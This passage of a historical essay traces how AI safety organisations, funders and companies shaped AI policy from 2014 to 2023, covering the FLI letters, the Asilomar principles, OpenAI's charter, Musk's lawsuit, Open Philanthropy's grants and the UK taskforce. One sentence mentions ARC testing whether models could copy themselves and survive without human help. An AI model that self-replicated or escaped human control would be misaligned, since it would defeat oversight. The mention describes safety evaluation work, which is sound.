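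In a brief public statement, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not explain the hiring freeze, and it gave Ough the same statement when he sent detailed questions. Staff believed that the faculty had deliberately stifled the institute. Hostility to the subject is a poor explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional way, was still operating in the same faculty when FHI closed.

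Oxford had given FHI the standing to reach ministers, but the university's rules later made the institute impossible to run. Much of the policy work had already moved to independent organisations that could hire quickly and take donations directly. Ord stayed at the university and moved to the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had also funded, to work on AI governance.

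## Open letters, principles and company charters, 2014 to 2020

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build a general-purpose AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010. Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through the Singularity Summit, was one of the first investors, and Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk invested later. Musk said afterwards that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit. People close to the Singularity Institute thus helped to pay for one of the first serious attempts to build the machine they feared, which fits the institute's original view that someone careful should build it first.

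DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale to Google conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work. The board might have been able to overrule Google's managers, but Google never named its members. According to later press accounts, it met once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. The arrangement was weak because Google owned the company and the terms were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping to them.

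### Puerto Rico and the first open letter

The Future of Life Institute raised the same concerns with the whole field. It invited experts to a closed conference, wrote a short statement of what they agreed on, and collected signatures from prominent people in AI. Journalists and officials then saw that the statement had the support of many scientists rather than just one small charity.

The first conference was held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding from Tallinn. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media, and participants needed permission to share one another's remarks. All three DeepMind founders helped plan the programme. Yudkowsky joined Legg on a panel about whether machines might improve themselves explosively, and his old opponent Bill Hibbard also attended. One session covered changes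 to the law, including rules for military systems, but the programme listed no serving government official as a speaker or panellist.

The open letter that followed called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Over 70 scientists had signed by 11 January, including the president of the main American AI association, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme, as the institute announced in its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015).

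The letter made concern about advanced AI respectable among people who would never have read LessWrong. It was also very easy to sign, because it proposed no law and no limit on anyone's work, so a company could support it without changing what it did.

### How the Asilomar principles came about

The follow-up conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where geneticists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for their research. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) thanked Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among other sponsors. Attendees included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei from OpenAI and Larry Page from Google. This time a panel on policy included Jason Matheny, from the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, and Irakli Beridze, from a United Nations institute.

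According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from existing reports before the conference, reduced them to a list of principles, surveyed the people they had invited, and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups proposed changes and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone present on their support for each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

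This is a good way to find out what a group can all accept, but the organisers had chosen the group. The 90% rule also favoured wording that people could support for different reasons. One principle warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agreed because he thought safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

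The last of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* commits signatories to the view that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and be developed "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". This is the clearest statement of the cosmopolitan commitment, and people from Google, Facebook and OpenAI took part in approving the list. But the principle restricts only the purpose of superintelligence, so a single government or company could build it alone and claim to comply by saying it was acting for everyone. Nobody is responsible for judging that claim, and none of the principles proposes a regulator.

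The programme also listed only one speaker from a Chinese company, Andrew Ng of Baidu. China, the country most likely to compete with the United States to build superintelligence, therefore had very little input into a promise about what states should do with it.

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, from the University of Wisconsin, Hibbard returned to his 2003 argument. He wrote that unless AI developers were open about their work, the public would have to trust technology elites both to follow the principles and to interpret them. The example of DeepMind's ethics board supports his point.

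California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution (available on LegiScan) that created no legal duties. The Future of Life Institute later took part in the UN Secretary-General's work on digital cooperation as "civil society champion for AI". Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) presents the principles as one of the institute's credentials. The method had won the institute access, although the principles were too general to work as policy.

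### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more on weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in early 2013, was already seeking a ban on weapons that select and kill targets without human control. Later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject. In July 2015 the institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban. Belfield (2020) counted about 4,500 researchers who had signed it in *Activism by the AI Community*, and the institute now lists 34,378 signatures in all. A second letter followed in 2017, when the treaty's parties moved their discussions to a formal group of government experts.

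Campaigners spoke privately with diplomats and made a widely viewed film, *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of killer drones. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected it was developing such weapons with the arms company Hanwha. KAIST soon declared that it would not develop them. This is one of the few cases in which a threat by researchers quickly led to a specific commitment.

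Yudkowsky had told Singularitarians in 2000 not to suppress technologies they feared. The institute was now asking governments to suppress one, so concern about superintelligence plainly did not require people to stay out of politics. A treaty among all states was also more consistent with its promise to serve all humanity than lobbying one government would have been. The weapons issue was also more practical to pursue, because it already had a negotiating forum, a body of law and experienced campaigners. Superintelligence, which worried the institute most, had none of these. That may explain why the institute asked for a treaty on drones years before it asked for any limit on superintelligence.

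The campaign has not yet won its treaty. In November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, countries agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without committing to binding rules. The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, complained that states had again decided it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

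A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiating a binding instrument. The campaigners had most of the world's governments on their side, so they had succeeded with what Yudkowsky in 2006 called a majoritarian strategy. But the convention works by consensus, so a few military powers could block an agreement. The campaigners therefore needed what he called a unanimous strategy, which he thought hopeless. The researchers had put the weapons on the agenda, but they could not give those powers a reason to abandon them.

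### Belfield's assessment

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, tried to explain what activism by AI researchers had achieved between 2013 and 2019. He looked at three groups of cases: the weapons campaign, efforts to promote ethics and safety, and protests by technology workers. He chose them as illustrations, not as a complete survey. He also interviewed activists and diplomats anonymously but did not say how many.

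He then compared the cases with two lists of conditions for success. One came from research on "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy aim. These groups tend to succeed when the issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, good data exist, they act early or on technical details, and they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met all five conditions reasonably well.

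The other list came from research on bargaining between workers and employers. AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace, and some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield also saw weaknesses in AI workers' bargaining position, since few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

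His strongest example of bargaining power is Google. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles. In August employees learned of a secret plan for a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that relying on staff to catch each bad project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

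Belfield concluded that researchers had some clear successes but had not obtained an international ban or stopped military research. This is a fair summary, but his method cannot show how much the conditions on his lists mattered, because he applied them to campaigns he already considered fairly successful, without a comparable set of failures. The Google protest is also weak evidence about AI safety organisations, because the people with power over the company were its own employees, most of whom had no connection with such groups.

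He warned that this power might not last, because more trained people would enter the field, they might share less of its culture, and the terms of debate would become more fixed. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove the promise not to build weapons, which suggests he was right to worry.

### OpenAI's founding statement

Musk and Altman tried to change the industry by joining it. On 11 December 2015, eleven months after Puerto Rico, they and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Thiel was among the backers, who committed $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. (Open Philanthropy added a grant in 2017.)

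OpenAI's founders wanted to "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). This required donors who would keep paying however expensive the research became and ask for nothing in return. The plan was reasonable for a laboratory of a few dozen people, but it became very hard to sustain once researchers found that better AI required enormous amounts of computing power.

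They also wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". To achieve this, OpenAI would have had to share its research or systems widely while holding back anything dangerous, and someone would have had to decide where the limit was. The MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the phrase the day after the launch, but the version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely".

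Musk told an interviewer at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had all the power. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected a first-mover effect, which would make it disastrous to publish instructions for building a superintelligence. Both men shared the cosmopolitan commitment, but they favoured opposite policies because they disagreed about how AI would arrive.

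### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with firmer commitments. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and repeated that AGI should benefit all of humanity. It also argued that OpenAI should build the technology itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The view that a group needs a leading laboratory to have much influence may be true, but it also suits the interests of people who want to run one.

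OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary cheats. Eight billion people have no practical way to sue, so enforcing the duty would require an independent body that could inspect OpenAI's accounts and plans and stop it from favouring investors. The duty would also need a rule for dividing the gains. Cheap access for users, a share of the profits and public control would all benefit humanity in some sense, but different people would gain from each.

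The next promise was to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A company that took this seriously would have to turn away customers, including governments, that wanted to use AI to dominate others. It would also have to limit its own power, which is awkward for an organisation that says it must stay at the cutting edge. The promise's scope depends on the word "unduly", which the Charter does not define.

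The most unusual and most demanding clause in OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with details settled case by case. The clause was meant to avoid a last-minute race in which everyone neglected safety.

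To carry this out, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival had acceptable values and a real commitment to safety, and estimate its chance of success, probably without seeing its secret research. The rival would have to agree to be helped, and OpenAI's investors, employees and customers would have to accept the company stopping its main work. The clause also has no effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead. Every laboratory may believe this in a close race, so the promise could fail in the situation it was meant to address.

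Competition law is another obstacle, because cooperation between rivals can conflict with the law's aim of making them compete. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield therefore examined the clause under the European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements. People inside the leading laboratories still worry about this conflict, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

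The clause also conflicts with the promise about concentrated power, since two leading projects working together would leave fewer people in control than two competing ones. Krishnamurthy, in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, prefers to keep technical leadership divided between competitors, which would spread power more widely but keep the race going. OpenAI never explained whether it considered concentrated power or a continued race the greater danger.

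### How the pledges fared

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first backers' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited both the cap and the promise to assist a rival as safeguards. In October 2025 a restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company's shares and the power to appoint its board.

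OpenAI's tax filings record a similar change. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI deleted almost all of the statement, including the references to safety and to freedom from financial pressure, and kept only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. That aim probably lasted longest because it was the broadest and ruled out the least. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) also noted the removal of the word "safely".

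On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the earlier promise to stop and assist a rival. Instead, he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the earlier promise because it includes governments and does not depend on a rival being ahead. But it is a prediction, and does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stopping.

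Euronews (2026) treated the change as the end of OpenAI's old promise to help a rival. But the Charter, which contains that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, when OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its policy work. It was therefore unclear which text would apply if a rival sought OpenAI's help.

One change improves the text by bringing it closer to the humanist commitment. The Charter had treated humanity as a beneficiary and given voters no role. Altman wrote that democratic processes, rather than laboratories alone, should settle the most important decisions about AI, though he did not specify which decisions OpenAI would give up.

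### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to win over its other leaders, as Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had misused $38 million he gave to support a nonprofit. The other founders replied that he had known of their plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

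Emails released in the litigation are better evidence of the founders' motives than their testimony a decade later, although lawyers chose which ones to emphasise. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while its staff earned start-up-style rewards, and said the project would support all regulation. A wish to benefit everyone, fear of a rival and an interest in money were therefore all present seven months before the launch. Yudkowsky had started building AI in 2000 because he too thought its development was inevitable, but he would have found Altman's support for regulation foolish.

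OpenAI's founders always meant something slightly different by "open" than the public did. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it could share the benefits without sharing the science. Musk agreed. The following year the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Sutskever, writing for Brockman as well, told Musk that the proposed terms could give him absolute control of AGI, even though OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. In the same email he asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. This dispute probably influenced the clause about concentrated power in OpenAI's Charter, which appeared seven months later.

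The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) lists Brockman's personal journal among the subjects of testimony. In entries from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, but also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk's side had quoted the journal out of context. Even so, the entries make it hard to describe the founders either as idealists whom money later corrupted or as businessmen who never believed their own statement.

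On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial in Oakland, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and they found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jurors stopped at this first question on the verdict form and never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

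No court has decided whether OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity created an enforceable duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, came closest to enforcing it. They let the 2025 restructuring go ahead only after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control.

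## Funding policy work and careers in government, 2015 to 2023

Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute's results in 2012, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder that paid for much of the field's policy work. Its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped Musk fund the Future of Life Institute's research programme. By the end of 2023 it had committed well over $100 million to think tanks, scholarships and fellowships that would give the American government advice and staff.

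### The case for working on AI risk

On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's argument for making AI a priority. A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An official could use this definition without believing in a Singularity.

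Karnofsky's main post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied three tests to the cause. On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole but feared misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and accidents with systems that pursued the wrong goal. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely. On neglectedness, he found that only a few organisations worked on these dangers, and that most of them were connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

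He was least sure about the third test, whether anyone could do useful work so early, since transformative AI might be more than a century away. He answered that philanthropists are good at supporting a field patiently while it grows. Even if the first research came to nothing, more people would understand the problem. He therefore wanted to build a "pipeline" of fellowships and similar programmes. This plan addressed a weakness in the Singularity Institute's strategy, which had put off political work until the need was obvious.

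Karnofsky was much more cautious about what these people should ask of governments. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm, because it would slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Bill Joy's critics had used the second argument in 2000. Karnofsky also worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention to it, which would lead to bad rules. He was willing to fund institutions that analysed when regulation would be wise, even if they argued against it for the foreseeable future.

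He had similar reasons for avoiding publicity. He thought alarming press coverage could provoke regulation, and that many AI researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. A funder with these beliefs would prefer private advice to a campaign, whatever the funder's politics.

Karnofsky knew that his advisers might be an "echo chamber". His staff contacted 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Many of the ideas behind the new funding came from the same people as before. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI.

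In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems would reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors would react to advanced AI. The strategic risks gave Open Philanthropy a reason to hire political scientists and former officials as well as programmers.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build advanced AI. That month it also gave $1,995,425 to Bostrom's institute (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). In October it gave MIRI, the oldest organisation that warned about advanced AI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

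Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership with OpenAI than about what its money would buy. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. He intended to press for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

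Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was commendable, but it also showed how small the field was, since some of the people best qualified to advise Karnofsky on whether to fund OpenAI worked there.

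Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner then lost her seat. The directors had the legal power that Open Philanthropy had valued in 2017, but they could not use it against the employees and investors the company depended on.

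### The Governance of AI programme

Allan Dafoe, who had written about policy for superintelligence with Bostrom, directed the Governance of AI programme within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the new field into three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covered what AI might be able to do, how soon, and what computing power, data and talent it would need. The second, AI politics, covered how companies, governments, researchers and the public were likely to behave, and whether they would race each other. The third, ideal governance, covered what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate.

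The dangers he listed included unemployment, inequality, stronger totalitarian states, unstable relations between nuclear powers, and a race in which developers neglected safety. Specialists in labour markets or arms control could work on these problems without accepting Yudkowsky's account of how AI would arrive.

The cosmopolitan commitment belongs mainly to the third part of Dafoe's agenda. A government has more immediate use for research on the first two parts, which can help it assess what its rivals are able to do. Dafoe's programme trained researchers to work on all three parts, and some of them soon moved to Washington, where officials were mostly interested in the first two.

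### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Its director, Jason Matheny, had just run the research agency of the American intelligence services. He had written an academic article in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, so he had known the Oxford group's concerns for years.

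Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that politicians would demand action more often as AI advanced, and that the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it was worth paying for good advisers before anyone knew what they should advise. It had asked leaders in defence and intelligence about Matheny, and believed that they respected him.

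Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would help change security officials' minds about technological superiority, through advisers they trusted. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued in the report *Technology Roulette* that these officials confused superiority with safety. A country well ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident, or end up in a war because each side fears losing its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy agreed, and thought that pursuing superiority alone could make the risks of AI much worse.

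CSET's staff and language suited that audience. The founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Toner, who had been studying AI in Beijing. The think tank promised nonpartisan analysis of AI and security, with particular attention to "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". It also promised to prepare staff and students for jobs in government.

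This choice made the concerns respectable in Washington. But an analyst who wants a hearing at the Pentagon has to show how a proposal serves the United States, and evidence about China's progress can easily strengthen the desire for superiority that the grant was meant to moderate. CSET's work on computer chips, for example, later contributed to the argument for export controls.

Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET was the largest early investment in AI policy, but the funder still feared regulation that came too early. It listed the risk that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring about "premature regulatory attention", and trusted the centre to communicate carefully.

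Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. Matheny moved to the White House in March, and in August Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $38.92 million over three years, so it evidently valued the institution as well as its founder. (According to a CSET article, the larger gift was $42 million and the centre's total funding was over $100 million.) Ben Buchanan, another member of the founding team, also went to the White House, where he became special adviser on AI. However, several of these people had held senior posts before Open Philanthropy paid them, so their later appointments are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

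### Scholarships, fellowships and RAND

Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, investigated the CSET grant and came to lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance. In March 2020 Open Philanthropy provided $593,540 in scholarships for study and training to people who wanted to explore careers in AI policy. In December 2021 it gave Georgetown $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and it added $239,061 the next year.

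A larger programme, the Technology Policy Fellowship, received $2,869,940 in January 2022. Fellows got training and a mentor, then a full-time post at a host organisation working on AI or biosecurity. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, the money went to fellows and some of the hosts. A congressional office or think tank could therefore gain a technical specialist at little or no cost.

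The Horizon Institute for Public Service took over this model later in 2022. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. Horizon places specialists in AI and biosecurity in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, and runs workshops and a careers website, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview with Zwetsloot, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), described the aim in its subtitle as supplying "tech-savvy public servants". Congress needed them because its members were starting to write rules for a technology that few of their staff understood.

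In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a large research institute that has advised the American military since the 1940s. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In October it gave another $10.5 million, which Matheny divided between the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and the research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms.

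These terms gave Matheny unusual freedom, which makes it harder to claim that Open Philanthropy dictated RAND's conclusions. But if Open Philanthropy chose him for his judgement, it had little need to give him instructions.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 a second large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for similar work. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had adopted the effective altruist idea of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the income. In February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund under Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, where he handled MIRI's 2017 grant. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

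Bankman-Fried was much less wary of politics than Open Philanthropy. In the spring of 2022, a political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a co-author of Bostrom and Dafoe, who was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn campaigned on preventing pandemics and lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. The spending attracted resentment and press attention, which Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

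Beckstead and his staff resigned from the Future Fund on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX went bankrupt. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Organisations that had counted on the Future Fund lost promised grants, and those already paid had to consider whether FTX's creditors could reclaim the money. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, then raised its standards because more applicants were competing for less money. The collapse left policy work more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and so on one couple's fortune, than it had been a year earlier.

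The damage to the movement's reputation reached people who had nothing to do with the fraud. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (October 2023) noted that Ought, a research organisation with Paul Christiano on its board, had taken $5 million from FTX's fund, and quoted a columnist who thought that recipients should return such money. It added that leading effective altruists had dismissed warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Open Philanthropy's method depended on officials trusting the judgement of the experts it funded, and the movement behind those experts had badly misjudged its second-largest donor, though none of this affects whether advanced AI is dangerous.

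### The British taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, as UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reported. Its chairman was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published a Financial Times essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". When he arrived in June, the department responsible for the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced systems.

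Eleven weeks later, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. They came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety groups. David Krueger, a specialist in alignment at Cambridge, was helping to plan the research, and Yarin Gal of Oxford was to direct it. The seven members of its advisory board were:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner for his work on deep learning
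- Paul Christiano, by then head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC)
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and leader of the medical profession
- Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise Sunak's AI summit

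The taskforce also chose six partner organisations. ARC's evaluation team tested whether AI models could copy themselves and survive without human help. The others were Redwood Research, RAND, the Center for AI Safety, a cybersecurity company and a group that studied public participation. Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of the six.

Hogarth's team wanted a "neutral third party" to test AI systems so that companies would not be assessing their own. Byline Times, publishing an investigation by a journalistic nonprofit called The Citizens, doubted that the taskforce was neutral. It reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, though it did not say how much had paid for research. It also pointed out that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, and that Google had given millions to Bengio's institute in Montreal. The department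 did not reply to its questions, including one about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The taskforce had promised in its report to apply the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest.

Christiano's position was awkward because he advised a public body that had chosen his own organisation as a partner. But security officials outnumbered alignment researchers on the board, which does not fit a takeover by one movement. A simpler explanation is that very few people knew how to test these systems, and nearly all of them either worked for the companies or had learned the skill in organisations that a few donors supported. A prime minister who wanted independent testers within months therefore had little choice. The most important effect of the early grants was probably to create a supply of experts before the British government knew it needed them.

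### What the Bletchley summit agreed

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Such phrases had once been confined to small mailing lists.

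The declaration created no duties. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also accepted that regulation should be proportionate and "pro-innovation". To support the shared understanding, the UK government commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, with advisers from the participating countries.

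On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, to carry out such tests. The companies' earlier promise to give the taskforce access to their models was voluntary, and the statement gave no government the power to block a release.

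The cosmopolitan commitment to all humanity was in the weaker of the two days' agreements. China could join that declaration, which said AI should be safe "for the good of all", but the practical work on national security went ahead among American allies and partners "with aligned interests", in the words of the second statement. This division was understandable, since governments do not readily share the results of tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons with a rival.

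### Politico's reports and the question of influence

The advisers' low profile ended in the autumn of 2023. In September Politico published an investigation that described how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans and raised concerns about ARC's role. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

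*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in Fortune, summarised the Washington report's evidence about where the fellows worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on two congressional committees that were developing AI rules. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

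Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the Horizon fellowship a conflict of interest and said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That may be accurate, but a programme that recruits people worried about advanced AI can still change which subjects a senator's office takes seriously without asking anyone to support a bill.

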